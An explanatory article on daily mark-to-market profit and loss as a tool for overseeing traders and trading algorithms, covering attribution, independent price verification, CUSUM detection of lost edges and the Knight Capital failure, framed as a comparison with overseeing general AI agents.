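# Daily mark-to-market profit and loss as a means of overseeing delegated trading, and what general AI agents lack

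## What is daily mark-to-market profit and loss?

Daily mark-to-market profit and loss is the amount a trading book gained or lost over one day, with every holding valued at its current market price, or the best available estimate of it, instead of at what the firm paid. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms calculate it at the end of each trading day, and many also update it during the day. Accountants need it for the firm's books, and managers use it to oversee the people and programs that trade with the firm's money.

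Oversight is hard because a trader or algorithm entrusted with many millions makes more decisions than any manager could review, often for reasons a manager can't assess. An algorithm that quotes prices in a few hundred shares may trade thousands of times in a morning. Even a trader who buys one bond issue and holds it for a month is acting on a view that may look foolish and turn out right. So the firm mostly limits what the trader or algorithm may hold and tracks what the holdings are worth, rather than judging each decision.

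People who delegate work to general AI agents (AI systems that carry out varied, multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision) have much the same problem as trading firms. Someone who asks an agent to rewrite a billing system can't check every step either, and usually has no daily market price to judge the work by. Whether the experience of trading firms can help depends on how much of their oversight comes from the daily figure itself, and how much from the limits, inspections and separate staff around it. Judging that requires knowing fairly exactly what the figure is and who produces it.

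### Positions, marks and a worked example

A position is a quantity of some instrument that the firm holds or owes, such as 10,000 shares or a contract to deliver oil in March. A mark is the price at which the firm values the position at a given moment. A trading book is the set of positions for which one trader or desk is responsible. Daily profit and loss is the change in the book's value over a day, including trades, income and costs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives a similar definition in *Appendix A to Part 255*, which counts dividends and interest along with changes in market value. If a trader borrows to hold a position, the cost of the loan is subtracted from the daily result.

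Marking to market records a profit or loss even if nobody sells anything. This is the main difference from valuing holdings at cost, where a trader could keep a loss off the books for years by not selling.

For example, a trader might end one day with 10,000 shares marked at 50.00, so the book is worth 500,000. The next day the trader sells 2,000 shares at 49.50 and keeps the other 8,000, which the firm marks at 49.20 at the close. Fees are 100. The book now holds 99,000 in cash and 393,600 in shares, and is worth 492,500 after fees. The day's loss is 7,500.

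Profit and loss attribution means splitting that result into causes. The convention is to ask first what would have happened had the trader done nothing, and then to add the effect of each trade:

| Cause | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Price move on the opening position | 10,000 × (49.20 − 50.00) | −8,000 |
| Selling 2,000 shares before the close | 2,000 × (49.50 − 49.20) | +600 |
| Fees | | −100 |
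| Total | | −7,500 |

The trader lost 1,000 on the shares sold, measured from yesterday's mark. Holding them to the close would have lost 1,600, so attribution credits the decision to sell with 600. This separates the profit or loss on the positions held this morning from the effect of today's trades. A manager who saw only the total would not know that today's trading had helped.

The Volcker rule, which restricts US banks from trading for their own gain, requires large trading banks to divide each desk's daily profit and loss between existing positions and new positions, with fees counted among the new. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is keeping the reporting requirement and puts the number of filers under its rules at 39, according to PolicyRisk's *Banks to Keep Filing Same Old Trading Reports, Yawn*.

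For a share the price move explains everything. Other instruments leave a remainder. Suppose another desk holds options on the same share. Their value depends on the share price, on the volatility that buyers and sellers expect (volatility being the standard deviation of the share's returns) and on the time left before the options expire. The bank's model supplies a sensitivity to each of these, and the attribution multiplies each sensitivity by the day's change:

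change in value = (price sensitivity × price change) + (volatility sensitivity × volatility change) + effect of one day passing + remainder

If the options gain 5,000 for every 1.00 on the share price, the fall of 0.80 accounts for −4,000. If a rise in expected volatility adds 2,000 and the passing of a day takes off 150, the explained loss is 2,150. If a full revaluation of the options gives a loss of 2,900, the remaining 750 is still unexplained. It may be harmless, since the sensitivities are straight-line approximations to a curved relationship. It may also come from a wrongly booked trade, a bad price in the system, or a risk that the model leaves out. Li's university thesis on the method also lists credit, interest-rate and currency effects as components, and still has a line for unexplained profit and loss. The SEC requires banks to escalate significant unexplained amounts for investigation,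 whether they are gains or losses.

### From the trader's estimate to a signed-off figure

In a small trading firm, one system may do all of this in seconds. A bank takes longer and involves more people, chiefly product control, the finance staff who produce and check the traders' results. *System Feeds, End of Day Rates and Profit and Loss Estimates*, a chapter of the handbook *Effective Product Control*, describes the route the data takes. Traders and salespeople enter each trade in a booking system. A risk system picks up the trade and values it using end-of-day prices and the bank's models. The valuation goes to the general ledger, where it becomes accounting entries, and then to the system in which product control builds its report.

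Meanwhile, the trading desk makes its own estimate of the day's result. Product control uses this as one input and compares it with the figure from the bank's systems. The comparison is useful because the trader knows what the book should have earned. If the trader expected a loss of 7,500 and the system shows a gain of 40,000, either the trader's understanding of what the book contains or the system's record of it is wrong.

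The next steps are to attribute the profit or loss to its sources and explain it in writing. *Profit and Loss Commentary*, in *Effective Product Control*, gives a sample day on which a business made 1,363,000. Sales staff earned 630,000 of that, all at the moment clients traded. Traders made the other 733,000, of which 729,000 came from market moves. Their new trades brought in 125,000 at entry but lost 100,000 as prices moved during the day. Amendments to trades added 17,000, while funding and fees together cost 38,000. Almost all of the traders' profit therefore came from prices moving in favour of the book. That might reflect good judgement or luck, and a manager would want to know how large the position was before giving the traders credit.

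The last step is sign-off, and banks differ in who signs what. For valuations, however, the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, expects the trading side to provide first estimates and an independent unit to verify them (*Accounting issues*, 2026). It does not want the people taking the risk to give final approval. The same guidelines treat attribution as a key part of valuation control, because a result that nobody can explain is often the first sign that a valuation is wrong.

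Producing and checking these figures takes a lot of labour. *All or nothing* (Mainelli, 2004) reports a survey of product control at nine investment banks, based on 20 interviews with department heads. The ratio of product control staff to traders ranged from one to one in areas such as derivatives to one to twenty for simple and exchange-traded products. Some of the banks issued quick "flash" reports first and final ones later, with an explanation of the difference. The survey is more than twenty years old, and automation has surely changed the ratios since, but the spread between them is the more lasting finding. Where an exchange publishes a price for everything in the book, a few people can check the results of many traders. For complicated contracts, the banks needed about one checker per trader, which suggests that much of the signal's quality comes from the people who check it.

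### Who checks the marks

Daily marking is quick, and many prices are used without being checked. Banks therefore also run a slower check, independent price verification, in which staff who do not report to the trader compare the marks with outside prices. The Basel Committee's *Prudent valuation guidance* (2019) distinguishes this check from daily marking, which dealers may do themselves. Under the guidance, a unit independent of the dealing room should verify the prices at least monthly, and more often if the market requires it. The *Independent Price Verification* chapter of the handbook *Effective Product Control* describes a full exercise at every month end and usually a smaller one mid-month.

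Banks check prices independently less often than they mark positions. The same Basel guidance defines marking to market as valuation, at least daily, at readily available closing-out prices from independent sources. This is simple enough for a listed share, but the handbook notes that banks take some of their end-of-day prices from the trading desk. For those positions, the figure that managers use to oversee a trader can depend for some weeks on prices the trader supplied. The Basel Committee accepts this because a periodic independent check should reveal any error or bias and lead the bank to remove inaccurate daily marks. That reasoning is plausible for honest errors but less reassuring for mismarking, where a trader records a price known to be wrong or chosen to flatter the result.

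JPMorganChase's *Fair value measurement*, a note in its annual accounts, describes how the bank values its positions. The risk-taking businesses estimate the values. A Valuation Control Group in the finance function, independent of those businesses, checks the estimates against prices it obtains itself and decides on any adjustment. Where no independent price exists, the group uses indirect evidence: the terms on which clients have closed out similar contracts, the cash a contract has paid compared with what the bank expected, or the trend in the position's profit and loss.

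### Three levels of fair value

How reliable a mark is depends on its source, and accountants have a standard way of grading this. A mark is an estimate of what they call fair value. The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards companies use in most countries outside the United States, defines fair value in *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* as the price for selling an asset, or transferring a liability, in an orderly transaction at the measurement date. This is an exit price, so it does not depend on what the firm paid or whether it intends to hold on until things improve.

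The standard sorts the inputs to a valuation into three levels, and US accounting rules use the same three. Level 1 inputs are unadjusted quoted prices for the identical item in an active market, such as the closing price of a listed share. Level 2 inputs are other inputs that someone outside the firm can observe, such as the price of a similar bond or the interest rates a bank uses to value a swap (a contract to exchange one stream of payments for another). Level 3 inputs are unobservable, so the firm has to estimate them. A typical case is a contract that pays out according to how several shares perform together. Its value depends on how closely those shares will move together over the coming years, and no market quotes that number. A valuation that mixes levels is classified by the lowest-level input that significantly affects the result, so a single significant unobservable input puts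 the whole contract in level 3.

JPMorganChase's *Fair Value Measurement* (2026) reports trading assets of $1,062 billion at the end of June 2026. Before the bank offset derivative contracts against each other, $643 billion was in level 1, $1,026 billion in level 2 and $17 billion in level 3. Level 3 was about 1% of the gross total, and well over half of the total depended on level 2 inputs, which outsiders can check but which are not simply a price on a screen.

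Even at one per cent, the bank's level 3 derivatives produced gains of about $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That figure excludes the hedges, which sit in levels 1 and 2 and may well have lost money at the same time, and part of it came from inputs that anyone can observe. It is still a large sum to come from valuations in which an estimate matters.

Even a level 1 mark can be higher than what a firm would receive from selling a large holding. The IFRS Foundation requires the firm to value the holding at the quoted price times the quantity, even where the market's normal daily volume could not absorb it and trying to sell it would move the price. This hardly matters for the 10,000 shares in the example, but with 10 million shares of a thinly traded company, the mark may be some way above anything the firm could collect. The Basel Committee therefore has banks adjust the values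 of positions that would be slow to sell, where appropriate, when they calculate capital.

### When the mark becomes a payment

The loss of 7,500 in the share example is only an entry in a report, but in futures markets a day's loss must also be paid in cash. A futures contract is a standard agreement, traded on an exchange, to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects from whichever side has lost that day. *Money Calculations for CME-cleared Futures and Options* (2015), a technical note from CME Group, the large Chicago exchange operator, describes the amounts as "banked in cash every day". As in the share example, the day's profit or loss is the change in value of the opening position from yesterday's settlement price to today's, plus the change in value of each new trade from its own price to today's settlement price.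 If the trader had held futures on 10,000 shares at the same prices and sold futures on 2,000 of them at 49.50, the account would have paid out 7,400 that evening, plus the fee.

The exchange sets one settlement price for everyone by a published method, so traders cannot choose their own. For corn, CME Group's *Mark-to-Market* explains that staff base the price on trading in the minute before 13:15 Chicago time. Account holders cannot carry losses forward. If paying a loss takes an account below the required deposit, known as margin, the holder must top it up or risk having the position liquidated.

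The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Settlement procedures* rule makes this custom a federal requirement in the United States. A clearing house must settle with each of its members at least once every business day, and the transfers must be irrevocable and unconditional. National Law Review's *CFTC Clarifies That Variation Margin Constitutes Settlement* describes the effect as resetting the value of every open contract to zero each day. A forward contract, which two parties arrange privately, can have the same economic terms, but in the traditional form described in CME Group's *Futures vs Forwards*, cash changes hands only after the contract expires.

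Daily settlement makes a loss harder to ignore because it involves people who have no stake in the trader's explanation. A trader can tell a manager that a mark is unfair and the price will recover, but the clearing house still requires payment, and someone in the firm's treasury has to find the money. A firm that owns shares outright, bought with its own money, gets no such demand, so its managers see the loss only in a report, which they can decide not to act on.

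### Four claims about the signal

People who cite trading as a model of good oversight usually have in mind four properties of the daily figure. All four are plausible on the evidence so far, but each needs testing.

The figure is available on the evening of the trade, whereas the manager of a building project may wait years to learn whether a decision was sound. But ordinary price movements make any single day's result too noisy to judge a trader by, and the loss of 7,500 could belong to an excellent trader or a hopeless one.

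Daily mark-to-market profit and loss is measured in a single unit, money, so a manager can add a bond desk's result to a share-trading algorithm's and compare both with a monetary limit without understanding either strategy in detail. Only items that appear in the book with a price can be added up this way.

Someone is answerable for each day's profit or loss. Banks organise trading so that each result belongs to a particular desk or strategy, and regulators increasingly insist on this. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's account of proposed US capital rules, lists what would make a group of traders count as one desk: a well-defined business strategy, common risk measures and trading limits, and trades booked together. Banks still have to decide how to assign some results. In the handbook's sample day, somebody had to divide the profit on client trades between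 the salespeople who brought in the clients and the traders who took on the positions.

Lastly, others can check it against prices that the trader does not set. This is probably the most important of the four, because without it the figure would be only the trader's own account of their performance, even if it were fast, simple and well-labelled. The check is strongest for futures, where the exchange fixes the price and the clearing house moves the cash, and nearly as strong for listed shares. It weakens through level 2, and in level 3 the checkers may have little more than a model and a few old transactions to compare with the desk's estimate.

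## How fast can it reveal a failing strategy?

Daily profit and loss exposes a large, sudden loss within hours or days, as when a software fault sends out thousands of wrong orders. A strategy that has lost its edge, meaning its ability to earn more than chance would, can go unnoticed for months or years. This can happen when competitors learn to exploit the same price pattern. The profit missing each day is small compared with the market's ordinary ups and downs, so the decline is hard to see. If a strategy's profits are normally very steady, a lost edge shows within weeks.

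### A software fault and a lost edge

A hypothetical strategy trades 100 million dollars with an annual volatility of 10%, so chance typically moves its yearly result by about 10 million dollars in either direction. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, is 2. If the risk-free rate is zero, the strategy earns 20 million dollars in an average year.

A year has about 252 trading days, so the expected daily profit is about 79,000 dollars. If each day's result is independent of the others, volatility scales with the square root of time, so daily volatility is 10 million dollars divided by the square root of 252, or about 630,000 dollars. That is eight times the expected daily profit. If daily results also follow a normal distribution, a strategy that is working as expected still loses money on about 45 days in every 100.

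Suppose a software fault loses 5 million dollars in an hour, or about eight daily standard deviations. Markets produce extreme days more often than a normal distribution would, but nobody would mistake this loss for bad luck. It would stand out even more to a firm that revalues the book during the day, since chance moves this strategy by only about 250,000 dollars in a typical hour. The US trading firm Knight Capital had a software failure of this sort in 2012.

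Suppose instead that the software works but the strategy loses its edge. It still makes and loses hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, but the average is zero instead of 79,000. The missing profit is about an eighth of the standard deviation of daily profit and loss, so no single day looks wrong. Losing days rise from 45 in every 100 to 50, or about 13 more a year, but chance alone can easily move the yearly count by 8. Over that year the firm forgoes 20 million dollars, four times what the software fault cost, while its capital remains at risk.

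### How long a record the firm needs

A lost edge becomes visible because the missing profit accumulates faster than the noise does. Write S for the Sharpe ratio before the failure, σ for annual volatility in dollars and T for the number of years since the edge vanished. By then the firm expected to have made S × σ × T, and on average the strategy has made nothing, so the expected shortfall is S × σ × T. The standard error of the total, which is the amount by which chance typically moves it, is σ × √T. Dividing one by the other gives a shortfall of S × √T standard errors. It reaches z standard errors when

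T = (z / S)² years

In the example, the expected shortfall after three months is 5 million dollars, which proves nothing because the standard error is just as large. After a year, the expected shortfall is 20 million dollars and the standard error is 10 million. The shortfall is then two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. A healthy strategy falls that far behind at a given date only about 2% of the time.

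| Sharpe ratio before the failure | Expected shortfall reaches two standard errors | Test has a 90% chance of flagging the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 43 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 11 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 10 trading days | 27 trading days |

The times in the middle column are optimistic, because a test at those times has only an even chance of flagging the failure. For example, strategies that had a Sharpe ratio of 2 before they stopped working will, on average, be exactly on the threshold after one year. Luck will have put about half of them above it and half below.

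A better chance of detecting a failing strategy requires a longer record. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (Bonacorsi, 2026) derives the exact length needed for chosen probabilities of a false alarm and of detection. The paper is about deciding whether a new trading signal is real, but the same calculation works in reverse for deciding whether a strategy is failing. It adds a second term to z, so for a 90% chance of detection the formula becomes T = ((z + 1.28) / S)². This formula gives the last column and increases a required record of one year to 2.7 years.

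The formula also holds only if the manager picks a date in advance and tests once, but managers who receive a figure every evening will look every evening. Anyone who applies the two-standard-error rule afresh each day will eventually flag every strategy, including the good ones, because a random total eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors. Statisticians have designed tests whose error rate stays the same however often the monitor checks. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026) uses one to monitor traders on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid whose positions other people copy automatically. The study also sensibly counts an alarm as an early warning only if the trader's account is still at 70% or more of its peak, since an alarm that follows the damage is of little use.

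### Why marking more often barely helps

Revaluing the book every minute instead of every day would let a firm see a sudden loss sooner, but it would do almost nothing to help the firm detect faster that a strategy has lost its edge.

The profit over a year is the value of the book at the end minus its value at the start, adjusted for money paid in or out, so the marks in between cancel. If a firm marked the example strategy once a second, it would have millions of numbers, but they would add up to the same annual total, with the same standard error of 10 million dollars. *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) proves the general result that the accuracy of an estimated average return depends only on the length of the record, whereas the accuracy of an estimated variance (volatility squared) depends almost entirely on the number of observations. If the average and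 variance are constant, using annual instead of daily data makes the error in the variance about nineteen times larger but doesn't change the error in the average.

Even volatility estimates improve only up to a point as marks become more frequent. At very short intervals, the recorded prices may come from trades made some time before the mark, and Merton warns that the resulting errors outweigh the benefit of further observations.

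Daily marking measures how much risk a trader is taking much better than it measures how good the trader is. In the example, a year of daily marks would estimate the 10% volatility to within about half a percentage point, while twelve monthly marks would leave an error of about two points. If a fault doubled the size of the strategy's positions, the larger daily swings would show within weeks, long before anyone could tell whether the strategy still had an edge.

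A lost edge shows up sooner when a trader makes more independent bets. A trader who makes one large bet a month gains no more evidence by watching it every second, but an algorithm that makes thousands of small, largely unrelated trades a day can average out much of the luck in its results by evening. High-frequency traders, who use very fast computers to trade many times a day, come closest to this. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) calculated the daily revenue of 16 such firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014, marking any shares still held at the close to market. They found large and persistent differences in revenue, and the fastest firms earned the most. Speed relative to rivals mattered because the fastest firm takes most of an opportunity before the others arrive.

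An edge of that kind could vanish almost overnight if a competitor installed a better connection. If the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 10, the shortfall would reach two standard errors in about two weeks. On the same 100 million dollars at 10% volatility, its expected profit would be about 400,000 dollars a day, against the same 630,000 of noise. Few strategies can earn that much on so much capital. A very smooth record may also come from a strategy that makes small gains while risking a rare, very large loss.

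### How a CUSUM chart works

A manager who wants to act on daily results without waiting for a fixed test date can use a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart. Engineers first used it in factories to detect when a machine had drifted slightly out of adjustment. The chart keeps a running score of how far results have fallen short and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

For the example strategy, the manager begins with two averages, 79,000 dollars a day if the edge is intact and zero if it has gone. The midpoint is about 40,000. At the end of each day the manager subtracts the actual profit from 40,000 and adds the difference to the score. If the score would go below zero, the manager sets it to zero. A few days might look like this:

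| Day | Profit or loss | Added to the score | Score at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +500,000 | −460,000 | 0 |
| 2 | −600,000 | +640,000 | 640,000 |
| 3 | +200,000 | −160,000 | 480,000 |
| 4 | −300,000 | +340,000 | 820,000 |
| 5 | +900,000 | −860,000 | 0 |

While the edge is intact, the score tends to fall by about 40,000 a day and keeps returning to zero. Once the edge has gone, the score tends to rise by the same amount. Without the reset, a strategy with several excellent years would build up a large credit and have to lose all of it before anyone noticed that the strategy had stopped working.

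The last reset also helps show when the trouble began. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) places the likely moment of change between the last time the score stood at zero and the alarm. Someone investigating the strategy would therefore first look for changes in that period, such as a new version of the code or a new competitor.

A simpler chart checks each day's result on its own and flags any that is, say, three standard deviations below expectation. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of these methods, explains that such a check ignores past observations, and that CUSUM's advantage is greatest when the change is small. In the example, a three-standard-deviation rule would flag a healthy strategy about once in 740 trading days, and would still take about 490 days on average to flag one that had lost its edge. A CUSUM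 chart with the same rate of false alarms would take about 165.

For the software fault, though, the simple rule is better. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that checking only the current observation is fine for large, abrupt shifts. The loss of 5 million dollars breaks a three-standard-deviation rule at once, but it would raise a CUSUM score from zero to only about 5 million, and keeping false alarms tolerable in this case requires a threshold of about 13 million. A firm that relied on CUSUM alone could get no alarm from the fault, so it needs both checks.

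### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold catches a dead strategy sooner and also stops more healthy ones. To see how much sooner, it helps to treat profit as a continuous random process with a constant drift. Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2015), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, give the formulas for this case. With h as the threshold in standardised units, they become, for a Sharpe ratio that drops from S to zero:

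average time between false alarms = (2 / S²) × (eʰ − h − 1) years

average detection delay = (2 / S²) × (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) years

For S = 2 and one false alarm every five years, the expression in brackets in the upper formula must equal 10, which gives h ≈ 2.61. Multiplying h by σ / S converts it into the threshold of about 13 million dollars. The lower formula then gives 0.84 years, or about 212 trading days. For S = 10 the bracket must equal 250, h is about 5.55, and the delay is 0.091 years, or about 23 trading days. Other tolerances for false alarms give other delays:

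| Average time between false alarms | Delay in trading days, S = 2 | Delay in trading days, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 92 | 15 |
| 5 years | 212 | 23 |
| 20 years | 356 | 30 |
| 100 years | 546 | 38 |

A firm with 100 strategies needs the very cautious setting in the lowest row. If each strategy has a false alarm every five years, the firm gets 20 a year, and its managers may well stop taking them seriously. To get that down to one a year, each chart must average 100 years between false alarms. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 can then stop working more than two years before its chart raises an alarm. With a Sharpe ratio of 10, the same caution adds only about three weeks to the delay.

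These delays are averages for the worst starting point, when the score is at zero as the edge disappears. If bad luck has already raised the score, the alarm comes sooner. For a given average time between false alarms, no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM chart. Some statisticians think this worst-case standard, known as Lorden's criterion after the statistician Gary Lorden, is too pessimistic. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, defends it for cases where the observations carry some information about what triggers the change. Trading seems to fit, since a run of good results can attract imitators who then destroy the edge.

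The numbers depend on assumptions that favor the monitor. Daily results must be independent and roughly normal, volatility must be constant and known, and the edge must vanish completely and at once. The formulas also assume continuous checking, so a firm that checks once a day would set the threshold slightly lower to get the same rate of false alarms. Most importantly, the firm must know the Sharpe ratio from before the failure.

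That last assumption is hard to meet, because the firm has to estimate the Sharpe ratio from the same noisy profits. After four years of results, the estimate still has a standard error of about 0.5. Suppose the example strategy's true Sharpe ratio had always been 1, but the firm believed it was 2 after a lucky start. The strategy's average profit would equal the midpoint of the chart, so the score would move randomly with no tendency to fall, and would set off the alarm after about 1.7 years on average. The manager might conclude that the edge had disappeared, when it had always been smaller than the firm thought.

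### From forty years to forty months

The best-known use of CUSUM on investment results is in *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Managers* (Philips, Yashchin and Stein, 2003), which considers how a large investor can decide which of its many outside fund managers deserve attention. Dan diBartolomeo, writing in Advisor Perspectives, traces the practice to IBM's pension fund, where the procedure sorted managers into good, bad and "we don't know". The fund reviewed a manager who moved from one class to another.

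Philips, Yashchin and Stein used the information ratio instead of the Sharpe ratio. The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark, such as a share index, divided by the volatility of that difference. The arithmetic is the same as for the Sharpe ratio. They cite a common claim that it takes 40 years to determine whether a fund beats its benchmark. They report that in 40 months CUSUM can detect a fund that only matches its benchmark, and that it can detect an underperforming fund even sooner.

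The documentation of *cusumActMgr*, a program that implements their method, sets a good manager's information ratio at 0.5, which is exceptional if it lasts five years or more, and a bad manager's at zero. With a false alarm every 84 months on average, the chart takes 41 months to detect the change from good to bad. The continuous-time formulas give the same result for S = 0.5. The documentation compares this with the 16 years that an ordinary test needs to reach two standard errors, as in the first row of the earlier table. The popular figure of 40 years is close to the 43 years in the last column of that row, where the test has a 90% chance of success.

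So the claim is correct on its own terms, but the comparison overstates CUSUM's advantage, because much of the time saved comes from accepting more false alarms. If a good manager triggers a false alarm every seven years on average, then by the same approximation about a third of good managers will trigger one within the 41 months it takes on average to catch a bad one. A test at two standard errors would flag only about 2% of good managers on its single test date. A false alarm every seven years is probably acceptable if the investor only uses alarms to decide which managers to talk to. If each alarm led straight to dismissal, the investor would lose many good managers.

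A large historical test suggests the caution is justified. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) applied CUSUM to managers of US and global share funds between December 1993 and May 2020, starting with managers whose recent results were above the median. Of those who later triggered an alarm, 52.8% failed to improve over the following three years, so an investor who dismissed every flagged manager would have been right only slightly more than half the time.

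The chart may still have been right about the past, since a manager's results may have been poor and then recovered. CUSUM doesn't distinguish a lasting decline from a temporary one. Morgan Stanley Investment Management tried to separate the two by removing the effect of general investment styles, such as a preference for cheap shares, and by comparing each manager with close peers. By the firm's own evaluation, its keep-or-drop recommendations were right 59.5% of the time with these additional tests, which is a modest gain.

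Removing known influences is still a sound idea, and the profit and loss attribution that banks already do can serve this purpose. If half the variance of the example strategy came from general market moves unrelated to its edge, removing them would raise its Sharpe ratio from 2 to about 2.8. The wait for a shortfall of two standard errors would then fall from a year to six months, a bigger improvement than getting the daily figure sooner could bring.

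### Edges that fade

All the delays so far are for an edge that disappears overnight. Traders more often describe alpha decay, in which a strategy's excess return shrinks over months or years as others find the same pattern. *AlphaAgent* (2025), which proposes a way to search for trading signals with language models, tracked several standard signals on the CSI 500, an index of Chinese shares, over five years. The correlation between each signal's forecasts and later returns started between 0.022 and 0.036, already tiny, and fell to around zero. These signals were the comparison for the paper's own method, which supposedly doesn't decay, so there was some incentive to make them look bad, but their decline fits the usual account.

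*Trading with the Devil* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated strategy built on TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, using prices at one-second intervals. The strategy's Sharpe ratio declined steadily, so there was no single day when a monitor could have seen it fail. The ratio did not change abruptly when the first or second version of the model was published, although publication might be expected to reduce profits.

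A gradual decline takes longer to detect than a sudden one. If the example strategy's Sharpe ratio fell evenly from 2 to zero over two years, the expected shortfall in profit would reach two standard errors about 2.6 years after the decline began, more than seven months after the edge had vanished completely. If the edge had vanished overnight, the shortfall would have reached that level in one year.

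Some trading signals may stop working before daily results can show that they ever worked. Bonacorsi considers a signal whose Sharpe ratio starts at 2 and halves at regular intervals. The half-life must be at least three years for the signal's entire lifetime of profits to support a test with a 5% chance of approving a worthless signal and a 90% chance of approving a real one. If the firm picked the best of 100 candidate signals, the test must also allow for the chance that the winner was just lucky, and the minimum half-life rises to 7.2 years. A firm that trades on faster-fading signals has to judge them partly on other grounds, such as whether anyone can explain why the pattern should exist, and limit how much it can lose while the results remain inconclusive.

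## What turns a visible loss into a halted strategy?

Seeing a loss within seconds saves no money unless somebody, or some program, then stops the strategy. When a fault loses money at a steady rate, the total cost to the firm is roughly

loss = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to act) + cost of closing the positions

The time to notice is the detection delay. The time to act runs from the alarm to the last bad order. It includes deciding that the alarm is real, finding the right switch and getting permission to use it. The cost of closing arises when a firm has to sell a large holding quickly, which pushes the price down.

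The software fault in the earlier example loses 5 million dollars an hour, or about 83,000 a minute. Suppose a monitor flags it after 2 minutes, staff take another 20 minutes to stop it, and closing the positions costs 300,000 dollars. The total loss is about 2.1 million. A monitor that flagged the fault instantly would save only 167,000 dollars, whereas staff who stopped it in 5 minutes instead of 20 would save 1.25 million.

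When a strategy has lost its edge, the time taken to notice matters far more than the time taken to decide what to do. The example strategy forgoes about 79,000 dollars a day, and a CUSUM chart may take 200 trading days to flag the problem. If the managers then argue for a week, they add only 2 or 3% to the cost.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars. Knight's trading for itself and its customers then made up about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. The fullest account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

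The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked when an order was complete, and had not retested the old function. The new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on, so when flagged orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending small orders to the market without checking whether the customer's order was already complete.

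The server did this with 212 customer orders, producing over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It also had short positions of about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up when the market opened, so they had nearly all of the 45 minutes to act. Their screen displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so viewers had to memorize them. Under heavy trading it lagged and gave inaccurate figures. It also had no connection to the router, so it could not block an order.

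The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit. At the morning's average pace, they would have passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop trading. The account also held positions from several other sources, which made it hard for staff to tell where the new ones came from.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and left its technology team to look for the cause while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. Suspecting the newest code was reasonable, but removing it activated the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Knight would have lost much less money by disconnecting the router before diagnosing it. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

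Knight could even have caught the fault before it lost any money. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to the router and named the old function in an error message. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

According to a footnote in the order, one trading group at Knight had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. Knight therefore already knew how to make a loss trigger a shutdown. It had not done this for the router, perhaps because people thought of the router as infrastructure rather than as something that could take risks.

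A profit and loss limit on the router might still have reacted later than a limit on positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Heavy buying tends to raise the price, which makes the shares already bought look more valuable while the buying continues. Much of the loss may appear only when the firm stops and tries to sell. A limit on position size does not depend on the mark in this way.

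Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders.

### Limits before the order leaves

The SEC's market access rule applied to Knight at the time. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. A screen that displays positions after the trade cannot meet the threshold requirement, however closely people watch it. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight 12 million dollars, far less than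 the fault had cost.

The European Union has a more detailed rulebook for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, sets out the checks that firms must in principle apply before an order leaves:

| Control | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders priced outside a set range |
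| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much money |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many shares or contracts |
| Message limit | Too many orders, changes and cancellations |
| Repeated execution throttle | A strategy that has run too many times without a person re-enabling it |

The checks on single orders would have done little to help Knight. Its 4 million trades covered 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each, so most of them probably looked ordinary, but the total was wrong. ESMA expects firms to check the small orders one by one and also to check their total against the original order, to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. Checking the total would have stopped each of the 212 orders once the customer's order was filled.

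Firms must apply these limits as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override or get round by splitting the order. They may add soft blocks at lower thresholds, which warn the trader but let the order through if the trader confirms it. Soft blocks help catch typing errors, but they leave the decision with the trader, whose judgement may be the problem.

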